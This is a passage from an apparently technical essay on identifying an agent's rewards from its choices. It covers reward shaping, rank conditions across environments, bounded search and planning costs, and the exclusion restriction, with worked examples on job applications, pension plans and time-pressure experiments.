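|---|---|---|
| Stay in the good job | 1 | 0 |
| Apply from the good job | 0 | −10 |
| Stay in the bad job | 0 | 0 |
| Apply from the bad job | −1 | 8 |

A worker with the shaped rewards doesn't care about having the good job itself, but he loves applying from the bad job and hates applying from the good one. As long as every application succeeds, he behaves the same as the original worker. If applications stopped succeeding, the original worker would still apply in 27 per cent of years at a cost weight of 1, because he plans imperfectly, while the worker with the shaped rewards would apply from the bad job almost every year.

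Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) gives the example of an analyst who studies when a bus company replaces engines and takes the cost of a new engine as given. Kang regards this assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict the agent's preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in a new environment. The shaped rewards in the table support their warning, because an observer would infer exactly those rewards if she assumed that staying is worth nothing in either job.

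Some machine-learning methods try to separate an action's appeal into immediate reward and future value. Kang shows that one well-known method of this kind, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, succeeds only when the reward depends on the state alone, each action's outcome is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. The worker's rewards do not meet the first condition, because applying has its own cost.

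### Changing only the cost weight

Suppose the observer watches the worker at two levels of difficulty with the same dynamics, and does not know his default q(a|s). In condition d,

log p_d(a|s) = log q(a|s) + (u(s,a) + γ·E[V_d(s′)] − V_d(s))/λ_d.

The value function has a subscript because it includes future planning costs, which depend on the condition. Subtracting condition 2 from condition 1 removes the default, as it did for a single choice, and leaves

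log p_1(a|s) − log p_2(a|s) = k·u(s,a) + γ·E[W(s′)] − W(s),

where k = 1/λ_1 − 1/λ_2 and W = V_1/λ_1 − V_2/λ_2.

Dividing by k gives the reward plus a shaping term. The observer does not know W and cannot find it by adding more difficulty levels, because shaping leaves behaviour unchanged at every cost weight. Varying the difficulty alone therefore identifies the rewards only up to shaping and an overall scale. If each choice is final, this problem does not arise, because γ is zero and shaping only adds the same constant to every option in a state.

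When each action's outcome is certain, shaping doesn't change the difference in discounted reward between two routes that start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps. For example, the worker could spend two years in the good job, or apply twice and return to it. Staying twice earns 1 + 0.9, or 1.9, while applying twice earns 0 − 0.9, or −0.9, so the difference is 2.8. With the shaped rewards, staying twice earns 0 and applying twice earns −10 + 0.9 × 8, or −2.8, so the difference is the same. In a maze where every route leads to the same exit, these comparisons might be enough for the observer. If the maze had several exits, they would not tell her how much the agent values one exit compared with another.

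### Two environments with the same rewards

To rule out shaping, the observer can change the dynamics or the discount factor while keeping the rewards the same. A shaping term that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment will usually change it in another. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains intuitively that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would alter the rewards in the same way.

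Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments identify the rewards up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that is easy to check. The formula for the reward must give the same answer in both environments:

λ·log p_1(a|s) + V_1(s) − γ_1·E_1[V_1(s′)] = λ·log p_2(a|s) + V_2(s) − γ_2·E_2[V_2(s′)].

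These equations are linear in the unknown values V_1 and V_2. Let |S| be the number of states, T_d(a) the table of transition probabilities for action a in environment d, and I the identity matrix. Each action contributes a block of rows,

[ I − γ_1·T_1(a) | I − γ_2·T_2(a) ],

and stacking the blocks gives a matrix with 2|S| columns. The rewards are identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. (The rank is the number of columns that cannot be built from the others.) It can never have rank 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choices.

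Suppose that in a second environment only half of the worker's applications succeed. The matrix is then as follows.

| | V_1, good job | V_1, bad job | V_2, good job | V_2, bad job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the good job | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in the bad job | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Apply from the good job | 1 | −0.9 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Apply from the bad job | −0.9 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

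In every column, the first two entries have the same sum as the last two. This is the only linear relation among the rows, so the rank is 3, as required.

Changing only the discount factor can be enough. Rolland and colleagues show that this works if the differences between the transition tables for different actions have a combined rank of |S| − 1, which means roughly that the agent's actions can steer it between all the states. The worker's actions meet this condition. An experimenter could change the effective discount factor by changing the probability that the task ends after each step.

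Rolland and colleagues checked the condition in simulations. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, which is 2 × 18 − 1. They also recovered the rewards on a grid of 100 squares where the agent sometimes took a random step instead of the one it chose. To recover them, it was enough to change either the proportion of random steps from 40 to 20 per cent or the discount factor alone.

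An observer who has to estimate the dynamics can't rely on the rank alone, because tiny estimation errors can raise it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which requires the matrix to be further from losing rank than those errors could explain. Even when the rank condition holds, the estimated rewards can be imprecise. If 99 per cent of applications succeeded in the second environment, the rank would still be 3, but small errors in the choice shares would cause large errors in the estimated rewards.

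An experimenter can choose environments that avoid this problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a perfectly rational agent whose rewards depend only on the state. An experimenter who can impose any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover the rewards up to an additive constant and a scale factor. When only a fixed set of environments is available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

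*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave rewards ambiguous in another. It also constructs a pair of environments in which teaching in the first transfers to the second but not the reverse. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose which dynamics to observe next, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

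### When the cost weights are unknown

Both Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume that the observer knows the cost weight and that it is the same in both environments. That is a poor assumption when the purpose of the second environment is to make planning harder. But the equations are also linear in the cost weights, so the observer can treat λ_1 and λ_2 as two more unknowns:

λ_1·log p_1(a|s) + V_1(s) − γ_1·E_1[V_1(s′)] − λ_2·log p_2(a|s) − V_2(s) + γ_2·E_2[V_2(s′)] = 0.

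Adding two columns, which contain the logarithms of the choice probabilities in each environment, gives the matrix 2|S| + 2 columns. Two changes to the unknowns always leave the equations true. One adds a constant to all the rewards, and the other multiplies all the rewards, values and cost weights by the same number. The rank is therefore at most 2|S|. If it equals 2|S|, these are the only such changes, and the rewards are identified up to a constant and a scale. The observer then also learns the ratio of the cost weights, and since both weights are positive, she does not need to know in advance which environment is harder.

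Suppose the worker's cost weight is 1 when every application succeeds and 2 when half do.

| | Every application succeeds (λ = 1) | Half succeed (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from the good job | 8.1% | 26.7% |
| Applies from the bad job | 60.4% | 50.2% |
| Log-odds of staying, good job | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| Log-odds of staying, bad job | −0.42 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the log-odds | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the original four columns, the first two rows have the same total as the last two. In the new columns, the totals differ by the sums in the table, 2 and 1. The new columns therefore break this equality, and the rank rises from 3 to 4, which is 2|S|. For the equation to hold, λ_1 × 2 must equal λ_2 × 1, so planning is twice as hard in the second environment. The remaining equations then give the rewards, and the difference in value between the good job and the bad one equals the cost of an application.

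This works because the future value gained by moving to the good job equals the future value lost by leaving it. When the observer adds the log-odds for the two jobs, the gain and loss cancel, leaving only the cost of applying divided by the cost weight. If applying had no cost, both sums would be zero and she could not find the ratio.

If the observer wrongly assumed that both cost weights were 1, the equations would have no exact solution. Rolland and colleagues' algorithm would still give an answer, because it solves the equations by least squares. With the reward for staying in the bad job set to 0, the worker's rewards calculated from the first environment would appear to be 1.5 for staying in the good job, 5 for applying to leave it, and −5.5 for applying to leave the bad one. The observer should therefore check how well the equations fit before she trusts the rewards.

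With only two actions, she uses all the independent equations to find the rewards and the ratio of the weights. With |S| states and |A| actions, |S| × (|A| − 2) equations are left over, which she can use as tests. A problem with 18 states and 5 actions would leave 54.

These results all require the observer to know the default. If she doesn't, she can observe each environment at two levels of difficulty. Subtracting the log-probabilities at one level from those at the other removes the default and leaves the rewards up to shaping and scale. Comparing the two environments then removes the shaping. The rank condition is the same, except that the last two columns contain the changes in log-probability between the easy and hard levels. The default can differ between the environments, as long as it is the same at both levels within each one.

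Rolland and colleagues show that their rank condition applies to any smooth, strongly convex cost, not just entropy. But the rewards the observer calculates depend on the cost she assumes, so assuming the wrong functional form can give her the wrong rewards even when the rank condition holds.

### State variables the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments identifies the rewards up to a single constant if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. This is true even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

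Suppose the worker's state also includes whether the economy is booming. Adding 5 to all his rewards during booms doesn't change his choices, because he can't cause or prolong a boom. The observer can learn how a boom changes his preferences between jobs, but not how much he enjoys booms. Similarly, if difficulty varies during a task and the agent can't influence it, the observer can't learn from the agent's choices how much it dislikes the hard periods in themselves.

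This ambiguity often doesn't prevent accurate predictions. In one of Rolland and colleagues' simulations, wind pushes an agent across a grid. Four environments with different winds did not identify the rewards but were enough to predict behaviour under any other wind distribution. Rawat and Rust also report that economists can answer some questions about new policies without fully identifying the rewards.

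In another simulation, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. There are 400 states, one for each combination of 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity. Two environments that differed only in the size of the productivity shocks gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the required 799. The 20 levels of productivity account for only a small part of this gap. Most of it arises because investment changes capital in the same way in both environments, so comparing them cannot rule out many of the shaping terms that depend on capital. The rewards became fully identified once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment.

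### Agents that search only so far

Limited planning can be described by a cost weight, or by an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything after that. Changing how far the agent looks can identify more about its rewards than changing a cost weight does.

Suppose the worker's cost weight stays at 1, every application succeeds, and he counts only this year's reward. His log-odds of staying are 1 in both jobs, which is the cost of applying. If he also counts next year's reward, they become 1.9 in the good job and 0.1 in the bad one. Each changes by 0.9, which is the difference in reward between the jobs discounted by one year, so the observer learns that the good job is worth 1 more. By contrast, a worker with the shaped rewards who looks only one year ahead would apply from the bad job almost every time. Shaping no longer cancels because the search stops before a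 later deduction offsets the last shaping bonus. In general, two search depths are enough if the agent's actions satisfy the same condition as for two discount factors, the observer knows the default, and the cost weight is the same at both depths.

But the observer must also know what value the agent gives to the states where its search stops. In this example the worker values them at zero. A chess player who looks three moves ahead instead judges the position at the end of the line. If the observer does not know how the agent assesses these states, she can add a potential to both the assessment and the rewards without changing behaviour, and the shaping problem returns.

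*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers an agent's rewards and its search budget together. The motivating example is a maze with two stars. An agent picks the orange star when both are easy to find, but heads for the blue one when the orange star is harder to find, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. A model with a limited search can explain this change, but a model in which choices depend only on the true value of each route can't.

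The observer specifies a search algorithm. Each agent, or group of agents, has its own distribution of budgets, which set how long the algorithm runs before the agent acts. She looks for the rewards and budget distributions that make the observed actions most likely, averaging over the budgets because she does not see them. This is practical if the algorithm improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point, because one long run then also gives the predictions for every shorter budget.

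Jacob and colleagues tested the joint inference most directly on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with a different reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and scored the positions they reached with a formula the observer knew. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a model that adds noise to optimal choices. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors entirely to mistakes in the inferred rewards. So even with simulated data and the right algorithm, the method inferred the budgets much better than the rewards. The formula weights each exit by its reward as well as its distance, so the rewards affect the agent's planning as well as its goals.

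Their second task used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. The budget is the number of times the speaker reasons about how the listener will interpret the words. The model inferred that the least successful players used words literally, while better players sometimes thought about the listener. It also inferred that speakers thought about the listener only when the colours were hardest to tell apart. A harder task can therefore lead people to plan more, because simple choices no longer work. The model predicted the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time when players were grouped by skill, against 83.9 per cent for a noise model. It did slightly worse than the noise model when rounds were grouped by difficulty.

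In their chess study, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wants to win. They trained a neural network on about 6 million moves to evaluate positions, then fitted budgets to another 75,000 moves. The inferred budgets rose with the time allowed for the game, the player's rating and the opponent's rating. When they grouped games by time allowed, their model, which varied how long the search runs, predicted 44.2 per cent of moves. A model that instead varied how widely the search explores predicted 43.6 per cent. These results suggest that the budgets measure something real about human planning, but they do not test whether the method can recover unknown human rewards, because the goal was assumed.

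### Changing the burden or changing the problem

Time limits, a confusing display or a simultaneous second task can make planning harder without changing what each action leads to. Other manipulations, such as new dynamics or a deeper decision tree, change the problem itself and often change how hard it is to plan. The table lists what each approach can identify, assuming a divergence cost, known dynamics and the relevant rank condition.

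| What the observer varies | What else she must know | What remains unknown about the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weight only | Which condition is harder | Shaping and scale |
| Dynamics or discount factor, with the same cost weight | Default and cost weight | A constant |
| Dynamics and cost weight together | Default | A constant and scale |
| Cost weight within each of two environments | Which level is harder | A constant and scale |
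| Search depth only | Default, cost weight and value where the search stops | A constant |

The same time limit can belong in more than one row, depending on how it affects the agent. If it makes the agent's choices noisier, it acts like a higher cost weight and leaves shaping unresolved. If it makes the agent search fewer steps ahead, it can resolve shaping. The observer cannot determine which effect occurs from the time limit alone, so she needs evidence about how the agent plans.

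A time limit on each move changes only the burden, but a single time limit for the whole game makes the remaining time part of the state, because thinking now leaves less time for later moves. The observer then has to include the remaining time in her model of the dynamics.

Deeper decision trees often contain outcomes that the shallower tree did not, which adds another difficulty. Comparing the two trees can reveal the rewards of outcomes they share, but the rewards of outcomes that appear in only one remain ambiguous. A better design keeps the same states and actions but changes where the actions lead, for example by making half of the worker's applications fail.

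If the agent already knows the dynamics, a confusing display changes only the burden. If it has to learn them from the display, its beliefs may also differ between conditions. Rawat and Rust point out that Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention covers only a single choice. Extending it to a sequence of choices would require treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state and updating them as it learns. The rank conditions do not cover this case, since they assume the observer can see the state and the agent knows where its actions lead.

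## Can a harder task change what the agent wants?

The methods that vary the cost weight attribute any difference between an agent's choices in easy and hard conditions to planning. But a harder task can also change what the agent wants, what it would do without thinking (its default), or who finishes the experiment. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that difficulty affects choices only through the planning cost. It requires rewards, the default, and the mix of people to stay the same across conditions.

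The term "exclusion restriction" comes from econometrics, where researchers need the same assumption to use an instrumental variable. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug helps people recover. Sicker people may be more likely to take it, which would bias a simple comparison between people who take it and people who don't, so she gives vouchers for the drug to a random half of the patients. The vouchers raise the share who take the drug by 50 percentage points and the recovery rate by 10 points, so she concludes that the drug raises recovery by 20 points among those who take it because of the voucher. The voucher is her instrument, and the exclusion restriction is that it affects recovery only by getting people to take the drug. If pharmacists also give useful advice to people who bring in vouchers, and this accounts for 2 of the 10 points, her estimate is 4 points too high. If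 the vouchers had raised uptake by only 10 points, the same advice would have caused an error of 20 points.

Difficulty corresponds to the voucher, and the planning cost corresponds to the drug. Randomly assigning people to conditions does not make the exclusion restriction true, just as randomly handing out vouchers does not stop pharmacists from giving advice.

### Other routes from difficulty to choice

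Time pressure makes thinking more costly, but it can also make the agent value its time more, which lowers the reward of options that take time to carry out. In one theory that Otto and colleagues review, mental effort is costly because it takes up resources the agent could use for something else, even daydreaming. While the agent is deciding, this lost opportunity is part of the planning cost. But suppose joining plan A takes half an hour of paperwork after the decision. Someone with a train to catch minds this more than someone with a free afternoon, so A's reward falls when time is short.

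The same theory casts doubt on whether a harder task always has a higher planning cost. When people match each letter with one shown N places earlier, daydreaming is presumably worth the same to them whether N is 2 or 3. Otto and colleagues point out that the higher level then has a higher cost only if the lower one left some capacity free for daydreaming. If it did not, the cost weight would be the same at both levels, and any change in choices would have another cause. *When do we experience effort?* disputes a related claim, that the feeling of effort signals such costs, which gives an observer some reason not to treat reported effort as a direct measure of planning cost.

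Stress may change tastes. An anxious person may care more about a guaranteed income than a calm person does. If reading sixty pages of terms makes someone anxious, she may choose a plan with a guarantee because she now values the guarantee more, not because she has thought less about the alternatives.

Getting the answer right can also be rewarding in itself. Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025), in *A robust measure of complexity*, model an agent that guesses which of two states is true. A correct guess earns the agent money and some private satisfaction, which the observer cannot see. They assume this satisfaction is a fixed trait of the agent that does not depend on the task's difficulty. This exclusion restriction is false if people take more pride in solving a hard puzzle than an easy one, because the reward for a correct answer then rises with difficulty.

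People may even enjoy the effort itself. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, review evidence that people value effort as well as avoid it. Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, tested whether people can learn to enjoy it. They had 194 people do the letter-matching task for money. One group earned more when a heart measurement showed that they were trying harder, and the other received the same amounts in random order. Everyone then did unpaid sums. The people whose pay had depended on effort showed more activity in a muscle used for smiling after working on a sum, especially a hard one. In this group, activity in the muscle also went with higher ratings of pleasure on hard sums. Kraus and colleagues excluded 11 people from the group paid for effort and only 3 from the other, mainly because of faulty equipment or misunderstood instructions,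 so the groups may have differed in other ways.

André (2026) argues in *Do people really avoid effort?* that people avoid wasted effort, not effort itself. On this view effort is a neutral cost, like spending money, which fits a model where the agent subtracts a planning cost from its reward. But some of the evidence for this view suggests that difficulty may also change the reward, by making success more valuable. According to Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy.

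Enjoyment of effort can bias the inference, depending on what the agent enjoys. If it gets the same pleasure from a hard task whatever it chooses, the pleasure cancels from every reward gap. If its pleasure is proportional to the amount of planning, the pleasure reduces the cost weight, which is harmless unless it changes which condition has the higher weight. Suppose the cost weights are 1 for an easy puzzle and 2 for a hard one, but pleasure reduces the second to 0.8. The agent then plans more on the hard puzzle, and an observer who assumes that the hard puzzle has the higher cost weight gets the sign of every preference wrong. If the pleasure comes from taking one particular option, such as the correct one, that option's reward changes relative to the others.

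An agent under load may also ignore an attribute, such as whether a pension rises with inflation. It then chooses as if that attribute were worth nothing.

Finally, people who dislike hard tasks may leave the sample. Suppose 60 per cent of people always choose plan A and 40 per cent always choose B, but half of those who choose B give up when they see the sixty pages. Among people who finish, B's share is 40 per cent with the one-page table and 25 per cent with the sixty pages. An observer would see B become more popular as planning gets easier and conclude that people prefer B, even though most choose A and nobody has changed their choice.

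Researchers disagree about whether this happened in experiments on time pressure and generosity. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, found a difference of about 10 percentage points in contributions when they counted only people who kept to the time limits. They conclude that their results overall are consistent with selection and no effect of time pressure. *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* argues that the effect is real.

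### How large the error is

To find the effect of a change in rewards, let s_d = 1/λ_d, and let condition 2 be the harder one, so that s_2 is smaller than s_1. Measure all rewards relative to plan C. Suppose option a is worth u(a) in the easy condition and u(a) + δ(a) in the hard one, while the default stays the same. The log-odds of a against C are

log(q(a)/q(C)) + s_1·u(a) in the easy condition,

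log(q(a)/q(C)) + s_2·(u(a) + δ(a)) in the hard condition.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

change in log-odds = (s_1 − s_2)·u(a) − s_2·δ(a).

The observer thinks this change is proportional to the reward. Dividing by s_1 − s_2 shows that the reward she infers is proportional to

u(a) − [s_2/(s_1 − s_2)]·δ(a).

In the pension example, s_1 is 1 and s_2 is 0.5, so the multiplier on δ is 1. If the second condition were only slightly harder than the first, with s_2 = 0.9, the multiplier would be 9. A small change in difficulty therefore magnifies the effect of a small change in goals, as happens with a voucher that persuades few people to take the drug.

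Suppose plan B has a guaranteed income, and the stress of reading sixty pages makes it worth one unit more. Everything else is as before.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, one page | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward, sixty pages | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Choice share, one page | 0.753 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| Choice share, sixty pages | 0.405 | 0.369 | 0.226 |
| Log-odds against C, one page | 2.084 | 0.489 | |
| Log-odds against C, sixty pages | 0.584 | 0.489 | |
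| Change in log-odds | 1.500 | 0.000 | |
| Inferred reward | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Harder planning should have lowered B's log-odds by 0.5, but B's extra reward raised them by the same amount. The observer therefore sees no change and concludes that the agent is indifferent between B and C.

The method gives a value outside the range of the rewards in the two conditions. B is worth 1 in the easy condition and 2 in the hard one, but the observer infers 0. With s_2 = 0.9, she would infer −8. At that difficulty, a rise of only 0.11 in B's reward would make B look no better than C.

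Some changes in reward do less harm. If the agent cares less about everything under load, and all the reward gaps shrink by the same percentage, the observer still infers their ratios correctly. This also holds if the gaps all grow by the same percentage, as long as that is less than the percentage growth in the cost weight. In the pension example, the cost weight doubles. If the gaps more than doubled, the agent would choose more accurately in the hard condition than in the easy one, and the observer would infer the reverse of every preference.

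A larger difference in difficulty makes the multiplier smaller. With s = (1, 0.1), it is 0.11. But a much harder task may also change the agent's goals more. Suppose B gains one unit of reward for each unit added to the cost weight. When the cost weight rises from 1 to 2, B gains 1 and the multiplier is 1. When it rises from 1 to 10, B gains 9 and the multiplier is 1/9. The error is 1 in both cases, so making the hard condition harder does not reduce it.

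A shift in the default has a similar effect. If the default log-odds of a against C are higher by ε(a) in the hard condition, the inferred reward is proportional to

u(a) − ε(a)/(s_1 − s_2).

The multiplier on ε is 2 for s = (1, 0.5) and 10 for s = (1, 0.9). For example, if the default odds of B against C double under load, ε(B) is 0.69, and B's inferred reward falls from 1 to −0.4 when s = (1, 0.5) and to −5.9 when s = (1, 0.9). We cannot tell from choices whether the reward or the default has changed, because raising a reward by δ in the hard condition has the same effect on the log-odds there as raising the default log-odds by s_2·δ.

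In Bronnikov and Tsakas's model, the agent's accuracy depends on both the difficulty of the task and how uncertain the agent is before it starts thinking. A student may do worse in one exam than another because the questions are harder or because she has prepared less. If a harder condition also leaves people knowing less at the start, their default may change unnoticed along with the cost of thinking.

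### Ignoring an attribute or no longer caring about it

Suppose A's reward of 3 consists of 1 for its monthly payments and 2 for protection against inflation, which the other plans lack. With the one-page table, the agent considers both. With the sixty pages, it chooses as if the protection were worth nothing, so A's effective reward falls to 1. The observer then infers a reward of 5 for A. She values the inflation protection at 4, twice its true value, because the agent ignored it when planning was hard. With s = (1, 0.9), she would value the protection at 20.

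The agent's choices with the sixty pages have two possible explanations. It may still care about inflation but have missed the clause, or it may have stopped caring while under load. An attribute's effect on choice depends on how much attention the agent gives it multiplied by how much the agent values it. If either is zero, the attribute has no effect, so an agent of either kind would make the same choices in that condition, whatever plans the observer offered. This is the same confusion as between V and λ, but for one attribute instead of the whole task.

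The log-odds method still fails if the neglect is a limit on planning, because it assumes a single cost weight for the whole choice, and this agent can think about payments but not about inflation. The inferred reward of 5 is wrong under both explanations, but they differ on what would be good for the agent. If it missed the clause, A is still its best plan and a clearer form would help it. A and B are equally good by the standards it has under load if it stopped caring. An observer who says that the agent's rewards stayed the same has already chosen the first explanation, and she cannot justify that from the choices made under load.

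Researchers who use surveys to study choices between products or transport routes face a version of this problem. They often find that people seem to ignore some attributes, including the price. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, reports that some researchers blame surveys so complex that they overburden people. But when Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues, in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked people why they had ignored an attribute, some answered that it did not affect them. Here, overload counts as part of the planning cost and indifference as part of the reward.

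Even measuring how many people ignore an attribute is difficult. The usual statistical model sorts people into two groups, one that shares a single weight for the attribute and one that gives it no weight. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that the second group also includes people who care a little. They cite an earlier study in which this model implied that 90 per cent of people ignored cost. In three datasets, they let the model estimate the weight in both groups instead of fixing one at zero. This model fitted better, and for most attributes neither group's weight was zero. When they instead kept a group with zero weight but let the weight vary among everyone else, the estimated share of people who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

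The opposite mistake is also possible. People who ignore an attribute lower its average estimated weight, so a model without a separate group for them makes everyone else seem to care less about it. Hess and colleagues say that their combined model reduces this confusion but does not remove it. The combined model can distinguish a small weight from a zero weight, but it cannot show whether a zero weight comes from inattention or indifference.

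### What to do when choices depend on the circumstances

Economists who judge policies by people's choices need a way to handle choices that vary with the circumstances. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a method that does not assume the agent has underlying rewards. They describe a choice by its set of options and its ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that an evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. In their sense, an option x is better than y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition.

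Suppose someone chooses plan A when given the one-page table and plan B when given the sixty pages, and never chooses C when A or B is available. On Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, A and B are both better than C, but neither is better than the other. They prove that the resulting ranking has no cycles, and that no other ranking that always respects the agent's choices distinguishes more options. But the ranking doesn't show how much better one plan is than another. The criterion also can't rank any of the plans for the agent in the original pension example, because that agent takes every plan some of the time. The log-odds method gets its information from the differences between conditions, which make Bernheim and Rangel's ranking less complete.

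Their method still requires a judgement about which features of the situation matter to the agent's welfare. One test they suggest is to imagine that someone else makes the choice for the agent. The colour of a car stays the same whoever chooses it, so colour is part of the option. The time at which the agent chooses no longer matters, so it is an ancillary condition, and so is the number of pages in the terms. Hunger and moods affect how the agent experiences the outcome, so Bernheim and Rangel treat them as states of the world, and an option then specifies what the agent gets in each state.

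This suggests a way to classify changes caused by stress. A person who chooses a snack under stress may still be stressed when she eats it, so a stronger taste for sugar can be a real change in what the snack is worth to her. Someone stressed by a pension form will not receive the pension for decades, so there is more reason to treat her stress as a condition under which she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts may classify such cases differently.

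Bernheim and Rangel also allow an evaluator to discard choices that the agent made without correctly understanding its options, for example because its attention or memory failed. Evidence of the failure has to come from something other than the choices themselves. Suppose a person chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the choice of x is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices in other situations. If a simple quiz showed that the pension buyer had missed the inflation clause, an evaluator could discard her sixty-page choice and conclude that A is better for her than B. But the evaluator could draw this conclusion from the easy condition alone, so comparing the conditions would add nothing.

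Goldin and Reck (2018) make stronger assumptions in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, which let them infer more about preferences. They assume that each person has a true preference between two options that doesn't depend on the frame, an arbitrary feature of the choice such as which option is preselected. They also assume that people who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option, that each person sees one of two frames at random, and that a frame never pushes different people in opposite directions.

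In their example, 40 per cent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out. The 40 per cent who opt in would also have agreed under the other rule, and the 35 per cent who opt out would also have refused. So 75 per cent of customers make the same choice under both rules, and 53 per cent of these prefer to share their data. The other 25 per cent follow whatever the company has preselected. Their choices don't show what they prefer, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent.

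Goldin and Reck apply this to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Of the 63 per cent of employees whose choice did not depend on the default, 78 per cent preferred to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on why the others follow the default. It is 75 per cent if employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have similar preferences whether or not they follow the default, and 69 per cent if people follow it when they have little at stake.

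Their approach uses difficulty as what they call a decision quality instrument, which changes how many people follow the frame without changing which option anyone prefers. Their examples include time pressure and having to memorise a ten-digit number. Suppose the figures of 40 and 65 per cent come from customers under time pressure, and that without it 45 per cent agree under opt-in and 50 per cent under opt-out. The share who choose consistently rises from 75 to 95 per cent, and the share who consistently agree rises from 40 to 45 per cent. So of the 20 per cent of customers who become consistent with more time, a quarter prefer to share their data.

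The researcher has to vary the frame, such as which option is preselected, as well as the difficulty. If she always preselected the same option, a person who took it at both difficulty levels might prefer it or might never have thought about it. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under every frame prefer that option. This assumption fails if people make the same mistake under every frame. For example, an employee who always puts off saving would count as someone who prefers not to save.

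A decision quality instrument needs its own exclusion restriction, and violations are magnified as before. Suppose 3 of the 45 percentage points come from people who refuse to share their data when rushed but really want to share it when they have time. Without this change in taste, the figures would have been 42 and 47 per cent, and only a tenth of the newly consistent customers would have preferred sharing. The 3-point change in preferences causes a 15-point error because the researcher divides the change by the 20 per cent of customers whose consistency changed. Goldin and Reck note that this kind of data usually cannot test the restriction. A researcher can test it in a setting where the frame has no effect, because the instrument should then have no effect on choices either.

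## What do experiments with time pressure and mental load show?

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments in which people choose while short of time or while holding something in memory. These experiments are directly relevant to the exclusion restriction, because an observer who wanted to make planning harder would probably use the same methods. In many of them, people under load appeared to become more cautious, more impatient or more generous. If load has these effects, rewards change with difficulty and the log-odds method gives wrong answers. But people under load may also just choose less consistently, as a higher cost weight predicts. Someone who simply compares choice shares can confuse a change in rewards with a loss of consistency.

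### How noisier choices can look like a change in taste

Suppose a person chooses between a sure amount of money and a gamble that pays $20 or nothing with equal chances. The gamble is worth $8 to her, and her log-odds of taking a sure amount of x dollars are (x − 8)/λ, with λ = 1 when she has nothing else to think about. A memory task might double λ without changing her tastes. Or it might make her more cautious, so that the gamble is worth only $7 to her, while λ stays at 1. The table gives the share of choices in which she takes the sure amount.

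| Sure amount | No load | Load makes her noisier | Load makes her more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| $8 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| $10 | 88% | 73% | 95% |

If an experimenter only ever offers a sure $6, the share of choices in which the participant takes it rises from 12 to 27 per cent, whether load makes her more risk averse or only makes her choose more randomly. He may well report that load causes risk aversion when it has only caused mistakes. If he only offers $10, the same mistakes make her look bolder, because she usually takes the sure amount and random choices pull her share down towards an even split. In choices about delay, randomness likewise makes someone who usually takes the early payment look more patient and someone who usually waits look less patient.

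Offering her amounts above and below $8 separates the two explanations, noise and a change in taste. Her preference is the amount at which she chooses each option half the time, and her consistency is how sharply her choices shift around that amount. Noise makes the shift more gradual, while a change in taste moves the amount at which it happens.

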